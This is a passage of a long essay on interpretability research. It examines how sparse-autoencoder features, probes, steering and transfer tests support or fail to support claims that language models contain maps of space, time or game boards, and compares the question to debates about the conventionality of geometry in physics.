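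Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. On their account, other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer. This rules out explanations that only get the outputs right. But an explanation in terms of matching pairs or givers and receivers does not come with activations, so comparing it with the network requires an alignment map. Measuring how closely they match also requires a metric. If two explanations are both slightly wrong, stretching one axis could change which of them is closer. Their account describes what a realist is looking for, but it still needs a choice of map and metric.

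### Choosing the units of explanation

The explanations so far take the layer as given and differ in how they interpret it. Many researchers begin by breaking its activations into simpler parts, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This separate small network rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, usually with a penalty for using many directions. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and describe what they have in common, such as a topic or a grammatical form. They call a direction described this way a feature.

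A dictionary can contain many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so the same activations can have several good dictionaries. Suppose a layer represents a red object as (1, 0), a square as (0, 1) and a red square as (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions "red" and "square" reconstructs all three, but it needs both directions for the red square. Adding a third direction, "red square", lets the dictionary reconstruct each object with a single direction. If all directions have length 1, the sum of the coefficients for the red square falls from 2 to 1.41, so a penalty on this sum favours the larger dictionary. Whether "red square" is a basic unit therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher allows and on the penalty.

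Training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations could produce different dictionaries. *The Dead Salmons* notes that recovering hidden concepts from activations has no unique solution unless researchers add information or assumptions. It also reports work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

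Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a definition of the right units. A dictionary consists of representational atoms if each activation is a sum of at most K of them and if no two atoms overlap too much. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which for directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. A theorem from signal processing then guarantees that each activation has only one such decomposition, as long as every overlap is smaller than

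1 / (2K − 1).

For K = 2 the limit is 1/3, and for K = 50 it is 1/99.

They score a dictionary on fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. Stability measures how nearly the dictionary meets the condition on overlaps. A stability of 98% means the condition holds if we ignore the 2% of pairs that overlap most and the 2% of activations that use the most atoms.

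Their own autoencoder, BiJumpReLU, had the highest average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and data that they tested. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia:

| Autoencoder | Values it keeps | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive values | 75% | 86% |
| TopK | The 50 largest values | 89% | 39% |
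| JumpReLU | Values above a learned threshold | 95% | 98% |
| BiJumpReLU | Values above a positive or below a negative learned threshold | 97% | 99.8% |

### Are the atoms discovered or stipulated?

The inner product that Hu and colleagues use is a stipulation. They recognise that the ordinary one changes when someone stretches a layer and adjusts the later weights, so they derive a new one from the atoms themselves. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, they choose the inner product that makes all the atoms perpendicular and equally long. Such an inner product exists for any set of atoms that forms a basis. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, are 45° apart by Pythagoras's rule, but they are perpendicular and have length 1 if the square of a length is

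Δx² − 2ΔxΔy + 2Δy².

So we learn nothing about the network from the atoms being perpendicular. When there are more atoms than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular, and how much they overlap becomes a substantive question.

With this inner product, stretching a layer and its atoms together leaves the overlaps unchanged. But the autoencoder that finds the atoms still measures its reconstruction error by Pythagoras's rule, so it might find different atoms if it were trained on the stretched layer.

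The theorem about overlaps shows that, for a given dictionary, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse decomposition. It doesn't show that only one dictionary is suitable, although the word "atom" suggests this. Both dictionaries for the red square meet the condition, one with K = 2 and the other with K = 1, and both reconstruct everything perfectly. Hu and colleagues also prove that if activations are made of suitable atoms, some setting of a threshold autoencoder's weights reproduces them exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that training finds those weights.

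The stability score depends heavily on how many atoms each activation uses. With TopK, each activation uses exactly 50, so stability is the share of pairs whose overlap is below 1/99. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score about 37%, close to the 39% in the table. If nearly every activation used eight atoms or fewer, random directions would score over 99%. But they would reconstruct the activations very badly, so achieving both high fidelity and high stability is much harder than achieving high stability alone.

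Even so, a dictionary could achieve perfect scores on both by making every activation its own atom. Each activation would then use one atom, and any two atoms that point in different directions would meet the condition. The dictionaries in these experiments were large enough to make this a concern. On the Wikipedia text, each layer of Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 atoms for 300,000 activations. In a later experiment on words and phrases from HowNet, a database of concepts, there were about 147,000 atoms for 123,000 entries. These sizes don't show that training produced such a dictionary, but testing on activations outside the training set would help to rule it out.

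The best evidence for discovery is that more stable dictionaries have more consistent atoms, even though consistency is not part of the definition. Hu and colleagues sampled ten atoms at each site in a model and checked how many of the inputs that activated each atom shared a common meaning. Stability and consistency had a correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder. Part of this could be a side effect of sparsity, because an atom that responds to very few inputs has fewer chances to be inconsistent.

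The atoms rarely matched human concepts one to one. HowNet describes its entries with basic units of meaning such as "district" and "morning". Only about 1% of these units corresponded to a single atom, and recovering a unit took between 54 and 62 atoms on average. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. But a very long dictionary would also tend to divide each concept among many atoms, so it would be useful to know whether a shorter dictionary needs fewer atoms per unit.

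Neither fidelity nor stability measures whether a second training run would find the same atoms, or whether the network uses them. To test both, someone could train the autoencoder several times from different random starts, keep the atoms that recur, and change each one to see whether the output shifts as expected from its supposed meaning. If an atom passed, there would be much better reason to call it a discovery, especially if the same procedure found nothing comparable in a random network.

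## How good is the evidence that models contain particular maps of the world?

Researchers have claimed that language models contain much more than individual features, including a map of the Earth, a timeline of history, or the board of a game that a model has seen only as a list of moves. Their evidence comes from probes, interventions and tests of whether a model can apply what it has learned to something new. The strength of this evidence depends on which rival descriptions of the network it rules out.

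### Reading places and dates from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures.

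The probes' scores are R² values, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. On names they had not seen, probes of the largest model scored 0.91 for the locations of places and 0.84 for dates of death. For places within New York City they scored only 0.36. Non-linear probes did hardly any better.

These scores show that the activations contain information about location, but they do not help to choose between networks A and B. A linear probe's accuracy cannot show whether a layout is to scale, because a probe retrained on stretched activations can undo the stretch in its own weights. It would then score as well as before, apart from a small effect of the penalty that Gurnee and Tegmark put on large weights.

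The geography could even come entirely from the probe, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Suppose a model has one unit for each country, so that places in Norway produce (1, 0, 0), places in Spain (0, 1, 0) and places in Kenya (0, 0, 1). These three vectors are equally far apart, so they don't form a map. But a probe with the weights 62, 40 and 1 will predict roughly the right latitude for every place, because the probe learned where the countries are from its own training data.

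To test whether their probes relied on a separate unit for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained them on every country but one and then used them to locate places in the missing country. A probe that relied only on such units would have no information about where those places were. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would average 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the average location but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has features for location, since units for larger regions could have the same effect. For example, a probe might place Spain roughly correctly because the model also has a unit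 for the Mediterranean.

Decoding also doesn't establish the shape of the layout. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that fits curves and curved surfaces instead of straight axes. The paper reports a curved timeline and a curved map in Llama-2-7B, based on the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. This is consistent with the linear probe results, because a curve can have a straight projection. But someone who had seen only the projection might have concluded that the model's timeline was straight.

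### How much of the map is already in the words?

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz repeated the analysis without a language model. He used static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. He represented each name by averaging the lists for its words, so nothing processed the name as a whole. He then trained the same kind of probe on the same places and people.

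The table compares GloVe, a set of static embeddings, with two language models. The last row shows how well someone would do if they knew only the correct country or century and guessed its average.

| Source | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: correlation within countries | Deaths: R² | Deaths: correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
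| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century alone | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 | none |

About half of the variation in location can therefore be predicted from fixed associations between words. Barenholtz looked for words that might explain this. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of southern places to words such as "dengue".

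Averaging the vectors for the words in a name also doesn't identify which place the name refers to. When Barenholtz instead used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about a single place or person, R² rose to 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. The difference is larger in kilometres, with a median error of about 760 km for Llama-2 and 2,450 km for the article vectors. But the comparison favours the article vectors, because each one already corresponds to the right place, while a language model has to infer this from the name.

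The last row of the table shows that a probe can achieve a high R² by getting only the country right, so a high R² is poor evidence that a model contains a map. A map should also put places within a country in the right order, and every probe did this badly.

Another result is more favourable to the map. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. If the model stored only countries, this would have left no information about location. But a new probe, trained on what remained, ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably captured less of this detail because getting the country right reduced its error more. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and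 0.39. The model therefore contains some information about location that neither countries nor these word vectors account for.

When whole continents were held out, however, every probe did worse than a constant guess. For places in the Americas, the Llama-2 probe's median error in longitude was 152°. This is evidence against a flat map that continues in straight lines from one continent to the next. It is weaker evidence against a curved map, because a linear probe would extrapolate badly from part of a curved surface even if the whole surface were accurate.

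Barenholtz found a similar pattern in two claims about inner states. Other researchers had used the activations of 25 language models to separate descriptions of pain from similar control sentences. The chance of ranking a random pain sentence above a random control was 0.91 to 1.00 with the language models and 0.85 to 0.88 with static embeddings. Using static embeddings also made it possible to identify which of 12 emotions a story's character felt, with 41 to 51% accuracy compared with 8% by guessing, although the instructions for writing the stories had banned the emotion's name and its synonyms.

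One could conclude from this that word embeddings also contain a rough map. Park's working definition requires only that a probe can recover the coordinates, so under that definition the only open question would be how accurate the recovery must be. The study does show that we can't conclude from a probe's accuracy that a model builds a map as it processes a name. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack maps, and the largest model he tested dates from 2023.

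### The board in Othello-GPT

A model might contain an accurate map without using it, so Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether changing individual units in Llama-2-7B changed its output. Setting one "time" unit to different values changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had appeared. Switching off one "space" unit harmed predictions most where the next word was "Europe", and switching off another mostly affected predictions of the codes geographers use for climates. These units clearly affect the output, but the space units could have these effects just as well by representing a region or a climate zone as by representing a coordinate.

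In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, flipping rows of the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves using only lists of moves. The researchers trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, and non-linear probes did much better than linear ones. When the researchers altered the activations to change the board that the probes read, the network's predicted moves changed too.

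Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried other labels for the same squares. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the highest accuracies in any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
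| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the colour labels and the "mine" and "yours" labels without losing information. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then m = c × p is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and c = m × p because p × p is always 1.

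But a linear probe cannot multiply. Suppose the activations store m and p:

| Disc | Player to move | m | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The values of m and p add up to (0, 0) across the two rows for black discs, and also across the two rows for white discs. Any linear formula therefore gives the same total for both pairs of rows, so it cannot be high for black and low for white.

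The new labels are a better choice of coordinates for the same content, since both sets describe the same board. But finding that "mine" is linear in the activations and "black" is not was also a discovery about the format. That difference survives any invertible linear change to the activations, even one that alters every distance between them. It also matters to the rest of the network, whose weights act linearly on the activations. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls these labels the more natural choice because the rules for legal moves depend only on whose disc is whose.

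The interventions do not favour either description. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The earlier method, based on the non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. Both methods worked because turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The translation between the descriptions cancels out, as in Anderson's recipe for rival theories of mental imagery.

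Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The unit could be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". The later weights might show that the model only ever uses the square, which would be a good reason to prefer the second description, but the first would still be true.

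The board also doesn't fully explain the network's moves. In the second half of a game, the network often settled on the right set of legal moves in a layer before the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Changing the board still had nearly the right effect in these positions, so the network may use both the board and simpler shortcuts.

### Steering along a curve

Interventions can also test the shape of a layout. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which gave a loop with the days in order. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also gave a loop,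 because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

They then compared distances between answers on the two curves. They measured activations by Pythagoras's rule and outputs by the Hellinger distance, which applies the same rule to the square roots of the probabilities. The table shows how strongly distances along the output curve correlated with two kinds of distance between activations:

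| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

To test whether the curve matters for the model's behaviour, they moved the activations from one day to another in small steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they took a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not next to each other. On average across the tasks, outputs on the straight path were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curved path.

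They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of answers. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. But the search could adjust 32 numbers, while each answer consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else, and only seven of these are independent because they sum to one. Many other paths would therefore produce the same answers, and the result depends partly on which of them the search finds.

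The finding about steering is more robust. If someone stretches the activations and adjusts the later weights to match, the curve and the straight line stretch with them and still produce the same outputs, but the distances change. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, so that neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. Tripling the circle's width puts Monday 1.37 from Tuesday, and Tuesday 2.55 from Wednesday. The behaviour would be the same, but the two sets of distances would no longer match so well.

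Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering requires the right geometry, not just the right direction. They describe three metrics for the same activations: one given by Pythagoras's rule, one that assigns longer distances to paths that leave the activations that normally occur, and one derived from the outputs. The last two lead to similar paths in their experiments. This is good evidence against a flat description of the weekdays, at least for the purpose of control. But in all the language tasks the answer was a day, a month, a letter, an age or a position, so the outputs displayed the structure the researchers were looking for. They acknowledge that concepts such as flattery may not show up so directly in the outputs.

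Another of their experiments is less convincing than it looks. They trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and distances along its activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve. But they calculated the "outputs", which were probabilities, from how close the activations were to the typical activations for each position of the car, so part of the agreement was built into the method.

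They also suggest that curves fitted to normal activations could exclude the flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, which can make almost any algorithm fit a network. Requiring normal activations is not enough to exclude these maps, because every swap in the previous section's invented lookup table ended at activations that some input really produces. The smoothness of the curve would have to exclude them, and a task with four inputs is too small to test whether it does.

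### A grid that goes unused

A model can contain an accurate layout and fail to use it when doing so would help. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words in a grid of 16 or 25 squares. The models saw only a long sequence of these words, each adjacent on the grid to the one before. As the sequence continued, the activations for neighbouring words moved closer together until their layout resembled the grid.

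The models then saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below, and had to apply it to a new word. Four models with published weights all struggled. They did best on the smaller grid, where they got about 40% right, but on the easiest version of the rule, naming any word that had been next to the new word in the walk would score 33%. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some of the models got more than 75%. So the models could often work out the rule, but could not apply it to the layout in their own activations. Reasoning models from 2025, such as GPT-5, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy also collapsed on grids.

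Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response. Wurgaft and colleagues also used a grid of 25 words, and they could control which word a model predicted next in the walk by steering along the grid's rows and columns. The same kind of layout can therefore affect the response in one context and be inert in another. An intervention shows that a model uses a map for the task tested, but showing that it uses the map in general would require testing many more tasks.

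### Orbits without gravity

Transfer to new tasks provides a different kind of evidence. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Both methods give the same orbit for a single planet, so a model that predicts orbits accurately might rely on either. But Newton's law also helps with new questions about force, since it directly implies that a planet at twice the distance would feel a quarter of the pull.

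Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this difference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on planetary orbits, gave it a small amount of data for a new task, and observed how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have extrapolated to the right forces. It predicted orbits very accurately, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. A program that searches for a formula to fit those forces found a nonsensical one.

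*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that the forces did not appear even in a GPT-2-sized model trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was unclear. With that much data, a shortage of orbits seems an unlikely explanation.

This is strong evidence that the model does not predict orbits by calculating forces in a form that further training can easily use. It does not rule out every Newtonian description of the model, because what a network learns from new data also depends on how it stores what it has already learned. The two small networks from an earlier section both multiply their input by 4, one with weights of 8 and ½ and the other with two weights of 2. If both receive the same correction, one small step of ordinary training changes the product of the weights in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 64.25 in the first network and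 8 in the second. The first network's answer therefore moves about eight times as far, although the two networks behaved identically before that step.

A retraining test can therefore detect internal differences that the complete input-output function leaves out. But some of these differences are only in scale, not in what the network represents. The test is most informative if a researcher cares about the new tasks themselves. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on the test also did better when fine-tuned for tasks that depend on the same world model.

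### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on lists of moves and tested them without retraining. They called a model sound if it always continues a legal game with a legal move. To test this, they wrote programs that play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective program plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal move.

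None of the models was sound. The models with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games, yet the best attack succeeded against one of them, trained on ten million random games, in 97% of attempts. The figure was about 39% for a model trained on 16 million games between people, but it rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity think that this model had been staying close to familiar positions. The ordinary test games were a finite and very misleading sample of the complete function.

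A model that makes an illegal move might have lost track of the board, or it might have had the right board and broken the rules anyway. Balogh and Jelasity investigated this with linear probes that read the position from the last layer. One of their attacks was designed to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible, and it was often less effective than random moves at provoking illegal ones. Of the illegal moves it did provoke from the model trained on human games, only 19% were legal on the probe's version of the board. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule the move out.

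They also calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the probe's reading, and the direction that would improve the next move. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model. They conclude that the decoded boards have little causal influence on the moves.

This seems to contradict the Othello experiments, but Nanda and colleagues changed the board in every layer, while Balogh and Jelasity looked only at the last one. By then the network may already have used the board to choose its move, and the board that the probe detects could be left over from that step. The angle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and stretching the activations would change the angle. The failure of the attack on the probe doesn't depend on angles, so it is better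 evidence that the last layer's board and the model's moves can change separately.

### Do separately trained models agree?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Agreement among many models might suggest that they had found the right layout if they had reached it independently, but all seven learned the same game from the same kind of data.

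In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is far more general. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on the debate, describes it as the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, may converge on a shared representation of reality. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as similar, because the activations depend on arbitrary coordinates. They found that these similarities matched more closely between vision and language models as the models became more capable.

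They also had a theoretical argument. Some networks learn by contrast, which means that training pulls together the activations of things that occur together and pushes others apart. In an ideal case, the dot product of the activations for two items a and b approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

For example, if dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5% and both in 4%, they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, and the value is log 8, or 2.08. If photographs and captions both record the world without losing anything, dogs and leashes occur together as often in each as they do in the world, so a network trained on either should arrive at the same dot products.

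Dot products determine lengths and angles, so the argument appears to supply the metric that behaviour leaves open. It can because contrastive training already uses the dot product to measure similarity. The middle layers of a language model don't have to use that measure, so the argument does not obviously extend to them. The assumption that no information is lost is also doubtful, since one photograph can have many correct captions and one caption can fit many photographs.

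The essay reports that Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model chose the same nearest neighbour about 13.5% of the time. With 15 million, this fell to about 0.1%. Models of the same kind continued to agree with each other, so the measure still worked. On a set of labelled photographs, each model chose a neighbour from the right category about half the time, but the two chose the same neighbour only about 11% of the time, regardless of the number of items.

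Agreement fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.1% in the larger set, but it rose relative to chance, from about 140 times the chance rate to about 15,000 times. Two models choosing at random would agree about once in a thousand times in the smaller set, but only once in 15 million times in the larger one. So the agreement isn't an accident, but it is much better evidence that the models agree about broad categories than that they share a detailed map.

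Nearest neighbours also depend on the metric, and they differ between networks A and B even though the two behave identically. Low agreement between two models therefore does not show that they contain different information. High agreement is more informative because identical behaviour alone would not produce it, but it still needs an explanation.

### Could shared data or shared training explain the agreement?

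Critics of the hypothesis point out that these models share training data as well as a world. Most language models learn from much the same text, and the photographs in large collections show what people chose to photograph, with cameras made for human eyes. If all this text placed Bristol in Scotland, every language model might well agree about it. Agreement between models trained on the same data is therefore not independent confirmation, unlike agreement between two separate surveys of a field.

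Detailed agreement is weakest between models trained on images and models trained on text, even though images and text are about the most independent sources of evidence available. A map learned from text can still be accurate, because nearby places do share languages, weather and trade, and text reflects this. But agreement between models adds little evidence that the map is accurate, because an inaccurate pattern in the same text would also have produced agreement.

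Training can also lead networks to similar internal geometries. If two of the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied both minimised the sum of their squared weights, they would represent the same items as similar, even though their task doesn't require it. But the resulting similarity matrix partly reflects arbitrary features of the input codes, so both networks would partly misrepresent the similarities among living things.

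## Where does the comparison with physics fail?

The comparison with physics fails in several places. One is that a network's map of living things can be wrong about them, whereas spacetime doesn't represent anything and so can't be right or wrong. The table lists the corresponding parts of the two arguments.

| Physics | Neural network | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the metric and compensating elsewhere | Multiplying a layer's activations by D and the weights that read them by D⁻¹ | Exact, if the next step only multiplies by weights |
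| Geometry of spacetime | Representation in a layer | Loose: activations can have a metric, but a representation also has content |
| Universal force | Later weights that offset the change | Loose: they correct what the network reads, but not what a probe reads |
| Field dynamics | Input-output function | Loose: field equations can change with the geometry, but the function must stay the same |
| Light cones, which limit what can affect what | Wiring between units | Loose: the wiring puts no limits on the metric |
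| No counterpart | Weights that anyone can read | Missing |
| No counterpart | The thing represented, such as the Earth | Missing |

Cain derived the first row. Nobody appears to have defended the other pairings in print, and some are open to dispute.

Reichenbach's universal force has to distort all instruments alike. The later weights in network B do not do this, because a probe trained on network A still misreads B's map. The probe is like a single rod in Poincaré's disc that does not shrink with the others.

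Field dynamics also correspond poorly to the input-output function. Field equations determine how one state leads to the next, as the weights do in a network. But matching the dynamics to the weights instead would make the weights correspond to both the dynamics and the universal force.

### Engineers can open a network

Physicists can learn about geometry only from matter and fields, such as rods, clocks, light and falling stones. An engineer studying a neural network isn't limited to its behaviour, because she can also read every weight, change any of them and run a thousand copies. Even if many different networks could produce the same behaviour, she can see which one she has.

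A researcher who intervenes on an AI system's parts may still not know what they do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of a component's role. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so it makes the silenced region's own contribution look larger than it is.

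Networks can mislead in the opposite direction. When researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Suppose that removing a head lowers the score of the right answer from 5 to 4.5. The head may normally contribute 0.5, or it may contribute 2 and have a backup that supplies 1.5 when the head is removed. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing the head while holding the backup at its usual activity. The score will be 4.5 in the first case and 3 in the second.

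Neuroscientists used a similar strategy on mice that had to remember a planned movement. When they briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, activity there soon returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side can therefore keep the plan and restore it to the other, which neither experiment alone would have shown.

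It is hard to know when such an investigation is complete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers must make when analysing a circuit, including the random seed, and concluded that evidence about circuits does not hold up under defensible changes to those choices. Researchers also have no agreed standard for success, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

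A realist about representation could reply that these problems are temporary, because enough interventions will eventually eliminate every false account. This is a good reply for accounts that predict different effects, as the two accounts of the attention head do. But it doesn't help with network B, whose map can be described as distorted or as accurate with unequal scales. Both descriptions predict the same result for every possible change to the weights, so they resemble the theories of the geometric trinity. We can therefore know from the weights which network we have and still not know which description of it is correct.

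### A network is finite

Physical theories usually assign values to fields at infinitely many points. A network has a finite number of weights, and a computer stores each with limited precision, so there are only finitely many networks of any given size.

That number can still be enormous, even for networks that behave identically. Computers store most weights in a binary format where multiplying by 2 is exact unless the result is too large or too small to store, just as multiplying by 10 is exact in decimal notation. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a power of 2 and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number therefore causes no rounding error. If ten powers of 2 are usable for each unit, a layer of 1,000 units has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ versions with exactly the same outputs.

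Theiss and colleagues studied how much these versions can differ in networks with one hidden layer. They described the layer's geometry by its similarity matrix, which is a sum of contributions from individual units. Tripling a ReLU unit's activation, for example, multiplies its contribution by nine. Units whose effects on the output cancel out also contribute, so a wide network's similarity matrix can mostly reflect units that have no net effect on its answers.

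They proved that the range of possible geometries grows with the width of a ReLU network until it reaches a limit, and that this limit does not depend on the function the network computes. The limit is extreme if the researcher's test inputs are affinely independent, which means that no input is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. The network can then match any chosen pattern of similarities almost perfectly, or almost perfectly reverse it. For P inputs, this takes no more than

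P(P − 1)/2 − 1

units beyond the smallest number that the function requires. That is 44 extra units for ten inputs and 4,949 for a hundred.

A finite size therefore does little by itself to fix the geometry. For deterministic automata and linear systems, the machine also had to be minimal to be unique. For the networks that Theiss and colleagues studied, even being minimal is not enough, because two of the smallest networks for a function can differ in more than the order, sign and scale of their units.

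Theiss and colleagues use a different, more successful rule, choosing the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that compute the same function. Under certain conditions, these networks contain no unnecessary units, and each feature affects the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function. Under one further condition, the matrix is unique and does not depend on the network's width.

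Applying the rule requires knowing the complete function, as their experiments with XOR illustrate. They found six different ReLU networks with two hidden units that solve the task. The six form two families, and the similarity matrices of one family are almost uncorrelated with those of the other. Both families give the right answers on the task but different outputs on inputs outside it, so they compute different functions. The rule picks one matrix for each function, so someone who knew only the answers to the task would still have two matrices to choose from.

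These results also weaken the argument that harder tasks narrow the range of rival representations. Theiss and colleagues reply that the range need not narrow if networks grow with their tasks, as they generally do in practice.

The fact that a network is finite does not limit the number of ways to describe it either. There are infinitely many metrics for its activations, and switching between them doesn't change the weights. Méloux and colleagues could count the explanations of their XOR network only because they limited themselves to explanations built from logic gates.

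Physics provides a parallel, because a theory set on separate points can be equivalent to one set on a continuous space. Grimmer (2023), in *Introducing the ISE Methodology*, constructs an example. He starts with a field that has values only at the points of a lattice and removes the link between the field's states and those points. He then looks for smooth changes to the states that have the same structure as movements through space. Finally, he builds a new space in which these changes are movements. On the lattice, the field can shift only by whole steps, but a smooth operation on its states fills in the fractions of a step. Treating this operation as real movement gives a continuous space.

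Similarly, a compact disc stores 44,100 separate numbers per second for each channel, and these determine a continuous sound wave if the wave contains no frequencies above half that rate.

Finite precision excludes some descriptions. The proof by Sutter and colleagues about unrestricted alignment maps assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. But a layer of two 16-bit numbers has at most about 4.3 billion states. If there are more possible inputs than that, some must share a state, and no map can recover the difference between them. This rules out any algorithm that still depends on that difference at that layer. However, a large language model has thousands of activations for every token, so finite precision excludes very little in practice.

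### Layers run in a fixed order

In relativity, a light cone marks out which events a signal from a given event can reach. A network's activations have no such structure, and its layers run one after another. In physics, the simpler setting leaves more room for rival geometries. Weatherall and Manchak found that an ordinary force can compensate for a change of connection in Newtonian physics, where measurements of time and distance do not determine the connection. They found that such a force cannot compensate for a rescaling of the metric in relativity.

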